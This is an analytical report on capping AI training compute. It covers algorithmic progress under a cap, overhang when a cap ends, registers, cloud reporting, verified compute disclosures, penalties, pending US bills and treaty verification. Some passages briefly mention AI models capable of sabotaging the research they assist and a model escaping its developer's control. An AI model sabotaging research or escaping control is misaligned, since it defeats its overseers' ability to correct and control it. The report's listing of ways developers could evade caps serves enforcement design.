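The method probably makes caps look less effective than they are, because it counts only published successes. It leaves out failed experiments, the earlier research behind each innovation, and most of the later work needed to check that the innovation still helps in large models. It also leaves out whatever OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind developed in private, possibly with much larger experiments.

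The estimate also has an error in the other direction, because these researchers had plenty of compute and little reason to use it sparingly. Under a cap they would run smaller experiments, abandon bad ideas sooner and look for methods that suit small models. The catalogue also excludes post-training, where Barnett thinks experiments may have used less compute.

He also counts every innovation equally. If the half of them that a cap would have allowed produced only a tenth of the gains, the cap would have slowed progress a great deal.

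### Gains that appear only at scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT measured how much compute individual innovations save. They trained small language models, changed one component at a time and calculated each change's compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more compute the old method needs to match the new one. Most changes gained less than 2x. All the changes together gained 7.9x over the LSTM, well short of the 21.7x predicted by multiplying the individual gains.

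They then trained LSTMs, early transformers and modern transformers at a range of sizes. The two types of transformer improved with compute at nearly the same rate, so the newer components gave about the same benefit at every size. The LSTMs fell further behind as compute grew. To match a modern transformer, they needed 7.9 times as much compute at an easy target loss and 29 times as much at a harder one. If the trend holds up to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the level the researchers use for 2023, an early transformer would be 352 times as compute-efficient as an LSTM. They estimate that the total efficiency gain from 2012 to 2023 was 3,360-fold at that scale and under 100-fold at small scales. Measured logarithmically, 88% of the larger gain comes from two changes whose value depends on scale, mostly the transformer.

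This matters for a cap because training compute was growing about fourfold a year over the same period. Some of the apparent yearly progress in algorithms may have come from using the same algorithms in ever larger runs, and that part would stop if runs stopped growing. The other innovations gave a gain of about 2.6x in eleven years, or 9% a year. If g were that low under a cap, the cap would hardly need to move. Gundlach and colleagues also point out that an innovation that helps at large scale can look unremarkable in a small experiment, so researchers under a cap might overlook it.

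The 9% figure is too unreliable to base a schedule on. The largest model in these experiments had 29 million parameters, and the 352-fold figure depends on extending a trend far beyond that size. The study covers innovations only up to 2023 and doesn't test improvements in data. Its findings also fit poorly with the two Alibaba models described earlier, since such a large saving in compute shouldn't happen if better algorithms helped only developers who were scaling up.

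In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) divided innovations in a similar way, into compute-independent advances, which help at every scale, and compute-dependent ones, which help mainly in large runs. They classed the transformer as compute-dependent, along with mixture-of-experts, a design that sends each token through only part of the network. They tested several innovations on nanoGPT, a small open-source language model, at two sizes. The compute-independent advances together gave a gain of up to 3.5x. The compute-dependent ones made the smaller model worse and had about no net effect on the larger one. These results fit the theory, but neither model was large enough to show the predicted benefit.

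The same researchers argue that limits on hardware can slow progress without stopping it, and they give DeepSeek-V3 as an example. DeepSeek trained it in 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta used 30.8 million on better chips to train Llama 3.1 405B, which performed no better. If Meta's chips ran at 40% of their rated speed, its run used about 4 × 10^25 FLOP. The illustrative cap would have prohibited that run but allowed DeepSeek to train an equally good model five months later.

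Sanderson and colleagues think mixture-of-experts helps most in training runs above 10^23 FLOP. The illustrative cap starts at 10^25 FLOP and, tightening threefold a year, takes about four years to reach that level. Any slowing of algorithmic progress would therefore probably be small at first and grow as the cap came down. But Gundlach and colleagues treat mixture-of-experts as a constant twofold gain, so it isn't settled whether its benefit depends on scale.

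How much a cap slows progress also depends on how algorithms and compute combine. Forecasters usually multiply them:

capability = quality of algorithms × training compute

On this assumption, capability under a fixed cap keeps growing as fast as algorithms improve. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme alternative in which better algorithms help only while there is enough training compute to use them. Even a sudden leap in algorithms could then not take full effect until compute increased, and a cap would eventually stop progress. The evidence on scale suggests that the truth is somewhere in between.

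*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates how many years slower compute growth would delay AI progress. Using OpenAI's forecasts of its compute spending to 2030, it projects that AI will complete month-long tasks with a 50% success rate in 2033 instead of 2029, with longer delays for longer tasks. The modeled slowdown comes from slower growth in spending, not a legal cap, and the forecasters call the scenario primarily illustrative. They estimate algorithmic progress at about 3.5-fold a year.

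That rate may already be out of date. In November 2026, METR reported that progress at Anthropic, measured by scores on well-specified tests, was very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of help from AI. Four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks at the company, but outsiders can't check the result because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). If algorithms were improving twice as fast, a g of 3 would become 9, and the 4.2-year delay from a fixed cap would shrink to 2.1 years.

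### Progress without more training

A training cap doesn't limit how long a finished model reasons or the software built around it, and the gains from these can be large. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the switch to reasoning models was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pre-training compute, though at a much higher cost per answer. If g is 3, that equals about two years of algorithmic progress.

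This can do only so much for a weak model. Calero (2026), in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, doubts that reasoning would have worked usefully in a model the size of GPT-2. But the illustrative cap lets companies keep their existing models, including any trained with 10^27 FLOP. They could keep building better software around those models for years, and use them to look for better algorithms. An estimate based only on training compute will therefore tend to overstate the delay.

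Lifland and colleagues suggest that companies should do AI research only with models that finished training some time ago, perhaps nine months, so that each new model has to wait before it can help build its successors. The rule would also delay the point at which the models doing the research are capable of sabotaging it.

### Capping research compute instead

Final training runs use only about 10% of the compute that AI companies spend on research and development, according to Calero. That figure comes mainly from one estimate for one company in one year, so the true share could be quite different. Most algorithmic progress comes from the rest of the research and development compute, which a cap on single runs would barely affect. The case for capping research compute gets stronger as AI does more of the research, because automated researchers run on the same kinds of chips as their experiments.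 One limit would therefore restrict both how many automated researchers a company can run and how much they can test.

Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that capping capabilities research at 15% of compute from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, the runaway acceleration they expect once AI can improve itself, by about a year. The estimate depends on how much compute companies would otherwise use for this research. In their invented disclosure the share is 64%, so the cap would cut research compute by a factor of 4.3. The estimate also depends on companies not using the other 85% to improve their models. Dean and Larsen admit that their basic disclosure system is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, though they think further checks could reduce the error to about 6%.

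By a rough calculation, a 15% share might delay progress by only about a year. If a company's total compute grows 4.1-fold a year, the rate Kumar and Manning assumed for the whole world, then 15% of its compute a year from now will equal about 62% of its total today.

Another way to check is to ask how much slower research goes on a smaller budget. Researchers run fewer experiments, so they find improvements more slowly. They also have less compute for training, so they need better algorithms to reach the same capability, and each further improvement is harder to find. In a simple growth model with both effects, cutting research compute by a factor of k stretches the time between two levels of capability by

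slowdown = k^((a + b)/(1 + b))

Here a is how strongly research output depends on compute, and b is how quickly improvements get harder to find. If a is 0.5 and b is 1, which are both guesses, a 4.3-fold cut in compute slows progress to a third of its speed. An intelligence explosion that would have taken six months then takes eighteen, so the delay is again a year. If improvements don't get harder to find (b = 0), progress is about half as fast and the delay is six months. The model leaves out growth in total compute, which would shorten the delay.

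Dean and Larsen say they published quickly and aren't very confident in any given detail. They think a year is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use it to set up something more durable. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, also published by the AI Futures Project, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an agreement with China. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* forecasts that even without such an agreement, limits on American compute would shrink the United States' lead but probably not eliminate it.

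Calero proposes three layers. The first is a hard cap on the FLOP each company may use for research in a year, including failed runs. The second is a progressive tax on research compute below the cap, with a threshold high enough that small firms pay nothing. The third is a cap on single training runs, to stop a company from putting its whole allowance into one model. Under a 15% limit, a company with 100,000 H100s could still perform nearly 5 × 10^26 operations a year at rated speed, enough for one model the size of Grok 4. A very large run is also harder to disguise as customer service than thousands of small experiments.

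The cap is for dangers that might appear suddenly at some level of capability, and the tax is for gradual harms that society needs time to adapt to. With a tax, companies can continue their most valuable research and drop the rest. As AI becomes more profitable, they will be willing to pay more, which relieves some of the pressure but also means the tax slows progress less. A tax is also harder to set than a cap, because the government has to guess how companies will respond to the price.

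Calero isn't certain that a slowdown is desirable, and raises two problems with limiting each company separately. A company could split into several legal entities, each with its own allowance, and everyone's algorithms would still improve through published research and ideas that spread between companies.

### What happens when the cap ends

A cap builds up overhang, but progress doesn't always jump when the cap ends. In AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, Zach Stein-Perlman argues that a cap leads to rapid progress later only if the government suddenly lifts it or developers find a way around it, and only if developers can then catch up with where they would have been. In one simple model of progress they catch up completely, while in another they resume at the old rate and stay behind by the length of the cap. He thinks the truth is somewhere in between but doesn't know where.

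Suppose leading companies can afford training runs of 10^27 FLOP in January 2027, but the government caps runs at 10^25 FLOP for two years and then abolishes the cap. Each year, algorithms become three times as efficient and a dollar buys 1.5 times as much compute. After two years, a company with the same budget can train with 2.25 × 10^27 FLOP, which is equivalent to about 2 × 10^28 FLOP with the methods of January 2027. The best legal model just before the cap ended was equivalent to 9 × 10^25 FLOP, so a single training run can increase effective compute by a factor of 225. If the cap had tightened threefold a year, the factor would be about 2,000.

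The company still hasn't fully caught up. Without the cap, its runs would have grown about fivefold a year, mostly through higher spending, and would now be equivalent to 2.3 × 10^29. It is behind by a factor of 11, or about eleven months at the uncapped rate. Two years under the cap were followed by a dangerous jump and left a lasting delay of less than one year.

Lack of practice could make the jump smaller. Stein-Perlman expects a run of 10^28 FLOP to go better if the developer did one of 10^27 the year before. A company going straight from 10^25 to 2 × 10^27 would skip several steps and use algorithms that nobody had tried at that size. He also points out that AI progress speeds up further progress, so a cap weakens some of the forces that would drive the catch-up. For example, better models bring in revenue that pays for more chips. Calero adds that if a slowdown lasted about five years,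 lower demand for chips would also slow hardware improvement. The illustrative cap might not have much of this effect, because companies could keep buying chips to serve customers, then use them for training on the day the cap ended.

Scarce compute could make the jump bigger. One reader of Stein-Perlman's post argued that a limit on compute would push researchers towards efficient methods they now neglect, some of which would work even better at scale. Stein-Perlman was sceptical, though not confident, because companies already have strong reasons to look for such methods. Barnett considers it plausible that strong caps would shift research towards innovations that need less compute. If so, a cap could raise g for small models and would have to fall faster to compensate.

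If the cap stays in place and developers can't evade it, no jump occurs. But as Calero points out, the overhang still increases what anyone would gain by exceeding the limit, and this makes the cap harder to enforce.

Raising the cap gradually also prevents a sudden jump. But in the example, a government that raised the cap fivefold a year, roughly the rate at which the largest runs grow today, would need more than three years to get from 10^25 to 2.25 × 10^27 FLOP, and by then companies could afford still larger runs.

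The timing of the slowdown also matters. Calero describes a critical window in which AI is capable enough for people to study and prepare for the danger, but not yet very dangerous. A six-month pause that ends before the window adds no time inside it. If progress then catches up during the window, people have less time to prepare than they would have had without the pause. Calero therefore prefers a slowly rising limit that lasts through the whole window, but accepts that a full pause could be better if there are no reliable warning signs, or if preparation would take longer than any slowdown allows.

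The illustrative statute has no provision for ending the cap. The legislature could limit how much the cap can rise each year, and that limit would apply even after the danger seemed to have passed. A later legislature could still repeal the law at once, and the companies with the most idle chips would have the strongest reason to ask for repeal.

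## Measuring compliance and enforcing the cap within one country

A cap slows nobody down unless the government can tell when someone breaks it, and that depends on how much hardware a violation takes. An H100 running at 40% of its rated speed performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, so

H100s needed = training FLOP / (4 × 10^14 × seconds of training)

Reaching 10^25 FLOP in 100 days takes about 2,900 H100s. The table compares this with the tightened caps that could apply in January 2030, assuming that an H100 rents for $2 an hour today and that a dollar buys 1.5 times as much compute each year as the year before.

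| Cap in January 2030 (FLOP) | H100s for 100 days | Rent at $2 an hour | Rent in January 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25, never moved | 2,900 | $14 million | $4.1 million |
| 3.7 × 10^23, after tightening threefold a year | 110 | $510,000 | $150,000 |
| 4.6 × 10^22, after tightening sixfold a year | 13 | $64,000 | $19,000 |

Rental prices vary with the contract, and these costs vary in proportion. MIRI's estimate of about $10 million for 10^25 FLOP works out at roughly $1.40 an hour. (The $80,000 given earlier for the largest legal run of 2030 used that price and a faster hardware trend.)

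Thirteen H100s fit in two ordinary servers. If chips keep improving by 1.65x a year, three chips sold in 2030 would do the same work.

### The dilemma

Enforcement is easier if a government leaves the cap at 10^25 FLOP, because it can watch for clusters of thousands of chips. But each year more people can afford a training run at that limit, and the run produces a better model. Lowering the cap fast enough prevents this, but the government then has to find violators with 110 chips, or even 13, among the universities and small firms that own that many for ordinary work.

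Monitoring becomes difficult even sooner. In the running example, the monitoring threshold starts at 10^23 FLOP and also falls threefold a year, reaching 3.7 × 10^21 FLOP by January 2030. A single H100 can complete a run of that size in 107 days for about $5,000 at today's assumed price, so nobody can inspect every such run.

Thirteen chips are dangerous only in the hands of someone who knows the best methods. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* found a 61-fold spread in efficiency, so the least efficient developer would need about 800 H100s to match what the most efficient could do with thirteen. While the best methods stay secret, inspectors can partly solve the problem by concentrating on the few companies that have them. This may not work for long, because researchers publish and change jobs, and the methods could be stolen.

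### Registering clusters and declaring runs

Enforcement starts with a list of who has the chips. The law could require the owner of any cluster above a certain size to register their name, the cluster's location and the number and type of its chips. Inspectors could compare the register with chip makers' sales records and with electricity use.

The cluster size that triggers registration depends on how long a violator might be willing to wait. About 800 H100s reach 10^25 FLOP in a year, and half as many do it in two. A threshold of 100 H100-equivalents would leave a wide margin at first, because a cluster that small would need almost eight years to reach 10^25 FLOP. Such a cluster would cost about $3 million at MIRI's 2025 prices, so hobbyists wouldn't have to register. But once the cap has fallen to 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP, the same cluster can reach it in 107 days, so the registration threshold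 has to come down too.

Next, a developer planning a run above the monitoring threshold would declare in advance the planned FLOP, the cluster, the dates, and any older models that the new one builds on or learns from. For example, 10,000 H100s would train the 100-billion-parameter model from earlier to 9 × 10^24 FLOP in about 26 days. If the cluster is still training it after 29 days, the run has probably passed the cap, and an inspector can tell this without seeing the model.

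A run's duration alone doesn't show whether it stayed under the cap. If the developer's engineers got the chips to 50% of their rated speed, the run would pass 10^25 operations on the 24th day, before its declared end. To catch that, someone has to check the number of parameters and training tokens.

### What cloud providers can report

Many developers rent their chips from cloud providers, who can do some of the checking. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that providers secure the systems they host, keep records for the government, verify what customers are doing, and act against customers who break the rules. The last role matters most for a cap, because a provider can stop a training run while it is under way.

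Providers can do much of this without reading customers' data or code. According to Heim and colleagues, they can use non-confidential information, most of which they already have, to tell whether a job is large-scale training or inference and how much compute it has used. In the running example, a provider would report any customer whose training passed 10^23 FLOP. That is about 70,000 H100-hours, or a bill of $140,000, and providers already track bills carefully.

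A customer who spreads a run across several providers might stay below each provider's reporting threshold. The regulator therefore has to collect the providers' reports and add up each customer's compute. In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist are fairly optimistic that authorities could detect workloads that developers split or modify to avoid regulation.

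Heim and colleagues cited Executive Order 14110 to show that the United States had begun to introduce record-keeping duties for providers, but President Trump has since revoked the order. A more lasting weakness of relying on providers is that the biggest developers own data centres. Google's cloud business can't act as an independent check on Google's AI research. Some other providers have invested heavily in the developers they host. To enforce the cap on the companies most able to break it, a government needs their internal records and an outsider to check them.

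### Verified compute allocation disclosures

The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, published a plan for such records in November 2026. It calls them verified compute allocation disclosures. Dean and Larsen's method has four steps, some of which this report described earlier as a way to define research compute.

1. The company logs every job on its chips. For a research job, the log includes the code and datasets, with pointers to any jobs or AI agents that the job started and to the agent that started it. For a customer's job, the log gives the customer's access key, the model, the number of tokens and whether the company later trains on the output. It includes a transcript unless the company has promised not to keep one.
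2. The company sorts the jobs into categories and estimates idle compute, such as spare chips, downtime and new racks that haven't started work. In the invented disclosure with no pacing, 7% of the compute is idle, 4% checks for misuse and another 4% goes to research that doesn't improve capabilities.
3. The company publishes the totals, how it calculated them, the likely errors, and descriptions of perhaps 30 projects that it says don't advance capabilities. It picks these at random, with larger projects more likely to come up.
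4. A third-party auditor verifies the disclosure.

The random sample makes large-scale mislabelling risky. Suppose 5% of the compute in the harmless category goes to capabilities research. The chance that a sample of 30 includes at least one of the disguised projects is 1 − 0.95^30, or 79%. If only 1% is disguised, the chance is 26% for one disclosure, but over 99% across a year of fortnightly disclosures. A reader would still have to recognise the disguised project from the company's own description.

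The logs could also help enforce a cap on lineages. With the pointers and the record of which data and models each job used, an auditor could trace a finished model back through the runs that contributed to it and add up their FLOP.

*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) explains that an auditor must establish both that the visible compute is doing what the company claims and that no other compute is hidden. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a way to check the visible compute without trusting the company's chips. Taps on the network record the traffic between machines, and small, simple devices commit the company to that record by storing a digital fingerprint of it. Auditors can then repeat parts of the logged work on separate machines with no outside connection and compare the results. These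 checks wouldn't reveal a cluster the auditors didn't know about, so they would also need the register.

Lifland thinks, with medium confidence, that nearly every plan for slowing AI down needs these checks, including plans that never mention compute. If an agency refuses to approve a training run, someone has to check that the company isn't doing it anyway on hidden machines. A rule that companies must monitor their models requires checking that they haven't switched the monitoring off in a data centre nobody inspects. The argument is convincing for any rule that leaves most of a company's research legal, but a complete halt would be easier to check. Lifland and colleagues suggest that a government could order companies to spend all their compute on serving customers, which would make any training job a violation.

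Dean and Larsen argue that extra auditing measures could limit the error to about 6%, even if a company was trying hard to deceive the auditors. No company appears to have tried the system, so the figure is untested. If it means 6% of a company's total compute, the system works much better for some limits than for others. A rule that limits capabilities research to 15% of compute would be weaker, since the true share could be 21%, but it would still restrict that research. But at a company with 100,000 H100s, 6% is 6,000 chips, which can perform 10^25 FLOP in 48 days. To rule out a hidden run of that size lasting up to a year, auditors would have to get the error below 0.8%.

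There is also no proof that auditors can sort jobs consistently when capabilities research is defined so loosely. Where companies promise not to keep transcripts, the auditor has little more than a token count to work from. An auditor's findings may not reach the public, as Anthropic's redactions of METR's evidence showed.

### Ways around the rules

Developers could try to get around a cap in several broad ways, and none of the countermeasures is enough by itself.

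| Kind of evasion | Main countermeasure |
|---|---|
| Splitting a run between accounts, providers or related companies | Identify the real owners and add up their use in one place |
| Labelling capabilities research as something else | Draw jobs at random, inspect them and repeat some of the work |
| Using machines outside the audit | Compare the register with chip sales and electricity use |
| Getting another company to do the research | Make developers declare such arrangements, and audit the partner |
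| Understating the operations in a run | Compare the declared total with the chips, the hours and the size of the model |

Research can be mislabelled or run on another company's chips without anyone telling an outright lie, so Dean and Larsen want each company to state explicitly in its disclosure that neither is happening. An executive who signs a false statement is much easier to prosecute than one who let a vague category grow.

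### Whistleblowers and penalties

A secret training run on 2,900 H100s needs engineers to keep it going, and any of them could report it, so whistleblowers are a cheap safeguard while the cap is high. They help less when the cap is low enough for two people with thirteen chips to break it.

Utah's House Bill 286 would have helped with enforcement. It covered developers that train models above 10^26 operations and would have given whistleblowers a right to sue, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). A House committee passed it without dissent, but the White House wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed", and the bill died. Its sponsor, Doug Fiefia, has since won a seat in the state Senate. Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026) reports that Fiefia plans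 to reintroduce the bill in the coming session.

Mandatory disclosure could also make a company police itself. Dean and Larsen suggest that developers start by including the figures in the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires, then move them into financial disclosures, where lying is riskier. They expect chief executives and boards to check the numbers carefully before signing off on them. These checks might expose a conspiracy among staff that the leadership didn't know about.

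To deter a company that thinks only about money, a fine has to satisfy

fine > gain from the violation / chance of detection

If a forbidden model would earn $1 billion and the regulator has a one-in-four chance of finding out, the fine has to exceed $4 billion to deter the developer. A fine based on the cost of the training run would be far too small, since 10^25 FLOP costs about $14 million. Even a huge fine does little to deter a small firm that can declare bankruptcy, so the people responsible have to face penalties too.

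Sanders and Casar propose the harshest penalties in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of their bill. Individuals who break the bill's bans or try to get around them could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the summary compares to the penalties for illegally developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes as a legal action that dissolves a company and permanently ends its business.

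Punishment comes too late if the model is dangerous and somebody has already copied it. The regulator therefore needs the power to stop a run in progress and to have the model deleted. The statute should also specify how to count compute, because two careful counts of the same run can differ by a fifth, as the example of recomputed results showed. It should treat honest mistakes more gently and keep prison for deliberate violations, because engineers who could go to prison over an accounting error would be afraid to report one.

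### A pact, a statute or a licence

The companies could agree on a cap among themselves, which would be the quickest route if American antitrust law allowed it. In October 2026 the law firm Holland & Knight analysed the legal risks of such pacing agreements. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. Some kinds of agreement, such as price fixing and limits on output, are illegal per se, which means that courts don't consider their benefits. Courts judge other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

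A promise by competitors not to train above 10^25 FLOP looks a lot like a limit on output. Holland & Knight thinks safety arguments would probably not save the promise if a court saw it as a bare agreement to restrict production. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected the engineers' argument that their ban on competitive bidding was justified because price competition would lead to unsafe work.

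Companies' antitrust risk depends partly on the wording of their agreement. They would be in a much better position if they agreed to pay for safety research together while each decided its own development timetable, but that agreement would contain no cap. Existing antitrust exemptions, such as the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, give only partial protection. Amodei's September essay acknowledged that some forms of coordination would need government mediation or an antitrust waiver.

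A company can still act alone, as Anthropic did when it committed to embedded evaluators, outsiders with access to its systems much like an employee's. Any company could also start publishing its compute allocation. Antitrust law generally leaves companies free to lobby together for a law, so they could ask Congress for the cap they can't safely agree on themselves. Another problem with a voluntary cap is that the company most tempted to exceed it is also the most likely to withdraw from it.

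A statute avoids both problems, since it binds everyone and obeying it isn't a conspiracy. It also allows for penalties and gives inspectors a right of entry. But the details of logging and auditing will change faster than legislatures can amend a law.

A government could handle those details by licensing large clusters on condition that their operators register them, keep logs and admit auditors. It could update the conditions by regulation and suspend a licence without first proving a crime. Export controls, which also work through licences, have shown how quickly such power can take effect. Anthropic says it halted access to two of its models on 12 June 2026 because of US export restrictions, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June and access returned the next day.

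An official who can switch off a company's product that quickly could also do it to punish a critic or help a rival. In the running example, it is probably best for the statute to set the cap, the tightening schedule and the penalties, and for the licences to cover only record-keeping and access. The licensing agency would then be unable to decide how much anyone may train.

Lifland and colleagues think the US government could already require companies to slow down with very little preparation, though preparing first would make the slowdown cheaper and more effective. They may be right that this is feasible in practice, but that doesn't settle whether existing law lets a president impose a cap. Companies with this much money at stake would probably challenge one in court.

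### The bills before Congress

None of the main federal proposals in December 2026 would cap training compute, and Congress has been slow to act even on milder measures. House committees approved eleven AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) comes closest to creating the enforcement system a cap would need, though it would not limit the size of the models that compliant developers train. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July. It covers developers that train models above 10^26 operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Their duties vary with the size of the developer and include risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident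 reports, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The government could also halt the deployment of dangerous models.

Trahan is rewriting the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The new version would add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors. Auditors could hardly check compliance without records of how a company uses its compute, so the new version might lead to something like the AI Futures Project's disclosures.

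The original Section 9(b) would have stopped states from imposing new duties on risk transparency, audits or incident reports, and it might well have blocked state laws requiring compute disclosures. Trahan's outline of the rewrite, released on 19 November, would allow state laws stricter than the federal one, but she had not released the full text by the end of the month.

The bill from Sanders and Casar goes much further, but it doesn't use compute as its measure. It would permanently ban superintelligence, which the sponsors' summary defines partly as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. It would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the capacity to deceive humans. Advanced AI development would pause until a new federal department wrote safety rules. After that, companies would have to submit plans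 before developing a model and get approval before releasing it, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

Regulators could interpret those definitions so strictly that some existing models already meet them, or so leniently that no model ever does. The summary doesn't give a compute threshold for the pause, so a developer couldn't tell from it which training runs would have to stop. A threshold such as 10^25 FLOP would make that clear, but compute is a poor guide to danger.

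Anthropic's draft bill, which it circulated to lawmakers in October, is much weaker. The government could block a model only if it posed an imminent threat of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or severe injury to more than 50 people. The threat would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Only a federal judge in Washington could order a suspension at the request of the Commerce Department, and the draft bars every other agency from doing so. Evaluators from a government registry would have to report such a threat within 72 hours. Companies could pay these evaluators as long as the fee didn't depend on the findings.

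A cap couldn't work under that standard, because exceeding 10^25 FLOP doesn't by itself create an imminent threat, and a regulator usually couldn't prove one before the model existed. The draft also gives regulators much less power than Amodei asked for a month later, when he wanted them to be able to block training that posed an unacceptable risk. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, quoted by Common Dreams, liked the essay but said that Anthropic "has to be judged on the basis of its actions", since the draft was the only federal bill it had supported.

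| Proposal | Use of compute | Could it stop a training run? | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Trigger at 10^26 operations | No, only deployment | Introduced in July, under revision |
| Sanders and Casar | None in the sponsors' summary | Yes, through the pause and the ban | Unveiled in September, not enacted |
| Anthropic's draft | Not reported | Only by court order, for an imminent catastrophe | Circulated in October |

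The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bills it hasn't passed by then will have to be reintroduced. In the next Congress, Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. That improves the prospects of a stronger law, but ending a filibuster takes 60 Senate votes. President Trump has resisted sweeping federal oversight (Los Angeles Times, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, 2026), and overriding his veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. Any federal cap before 2029 would therefore need either his signature or many Republican votes.

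## Enforcing the cap across borders

Under an American cap, inspectors could enter a data centre in Texas but not one in Inner Mongolia. Extending the cap abroad requires a treaty, and a government responsible for enforcing the treaty at home may itself break it. That government controls the police, the electricity records and the inspectors' visas, and it could hide a training run on a military base. Each side therefore wants evidence it can gather or check for itself, but neither wants to reveal its own military or commercial secrets to provide that evidence.

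### What inspectors can establish

Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that any collection of chips big enough to break an agreement must be controlled. This involves three tasks: stopping forbidden runs in monitored facilities, making sure new chips go to those facilities, and finding hidden chips. The eight proposals they compare concentrate on the first task.

New chips are fairly easy to track because so few companies make them. TSMC in Taiwan produces almost all advanced processors, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only ASML in the Netherlands builds the most advanced lithography machines. If tracking failed, governments could halt production at a handful of factories.

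Ansari rates how ready 20 governance mechanisms are. "Near-term" ones need engineering but no fundamental research. Those that need research are plausible but have no working prototype, and speculative ones have no clear route to being built. The main methods compare as follows:

| Method | What it can establish | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Registry of chips from factory to destruction | Who should have which chips | Near-term |
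| Inspection of a site | What hardware is there | Now |
| Satellite, infrared and electricity monitoring | That a large facility exists | Now, for coarse detection |
| Timing a chip's replies to known servers | Roughly where the chip is | Near-term, in software |
| Classifying work by power and network use | Whether chips are training a model | Now, if the operator cooperates |
| Proof of training | That a run happened as declared | Needs research |
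| Operation counters on the chip | How many FLOP the chip performed | Needs research |
| Off-switches on the chip | That a chip stops without permission | Needs research |
| Joint cryptographic approval of each run | That every government agreed to it | Speculative |

A server can check a chip's location by timing its reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the chip is nearby. A network of several dozen servers might cost under $1 million over several years. To prove how it trained a model, a developer would save copies of the model at intervals during training and record the data used between them. An inspector could then repeat the training from one copy and check whether it produced the next.

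Classifiers have recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model, but nobody has systematically tested them against an operator who disguises the work. The methods that are ready generally show where chips are, but enforcing a cap in FLOP requires knowing what the chips computed. Until methods for determining that are ready, on-site inspectors would have to work it out from developers' records.

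### Finding hidden chips

Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as a cap is lowered. Satellites can reliably find facilities of roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draw about 10 megawatts and need distinctive cooling equipment. A facility a tenth of that size uses chillers like those on hospitals and hotels, and a hundred H100-equivalents fit in a 12-metre container.

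The evidence for the 10,000 figure is one open analysis of satellite images, in which a classifier found every facility above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better. Electricity records are of limited help, because a paper mill or a cryptocurrency mine could also draw a steady 10 megawatts.

A facility with 10,000 H100s is about the smallest that satellites can find. Running at 40% of their rated speed, the chips would reach 10^25 FLOP in 29 days, so the facility could break the illustrative cap every month. It would need almost eight years to reach 10^27 FLOP, the highest cap anyone has proposed. Inspectors relying on satellites alone could therefore enforce only a cap near the top of the proposed range.

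These figures also assume that nobody is trying to hide the building. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out deliberately concealed facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. Counting chips gives a rough upper limit on hidden computing power. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Governments could probably trace much of the remainder, which would leave around a million unaccounted for. Those chips could supply hundreds of hidden clusters, each able to exceed the illustrative cap within 100 days, though it is unlikely that all of them belong to people evading the cap.

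### MIRI's enforcement design

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at MIRI, which caps training at 10^24 FLOP, would use satellites and also require any set of chips with more than the capacity of 16 H100s to be in a declared, monitored facility. The definition covers chips in one building and chips in different places that work together over a network.

The main steps are:

1. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each country finds its clusters above the line, moves them into declared facilities where necessary, and submits a register with locations and serial numbers. It updates the register at least every 90 days.
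2. Inspectors follow new chips from the factory to a declared facility. Owners give 14 days' notice before moving chips, and broken chips count as working ones until officials certify their destruction.
3. Inspectors, cameras and measurements of power and network traffic show what the chips are doing. If the treaty's technical body can't tell whether a use is legal, the operator has to switch the chips off.
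4. A country that suspects a secret site can ask for a challenge inspection. Once the treaty's Executive Council approves it, the host has 24 hours to let inspectors in.

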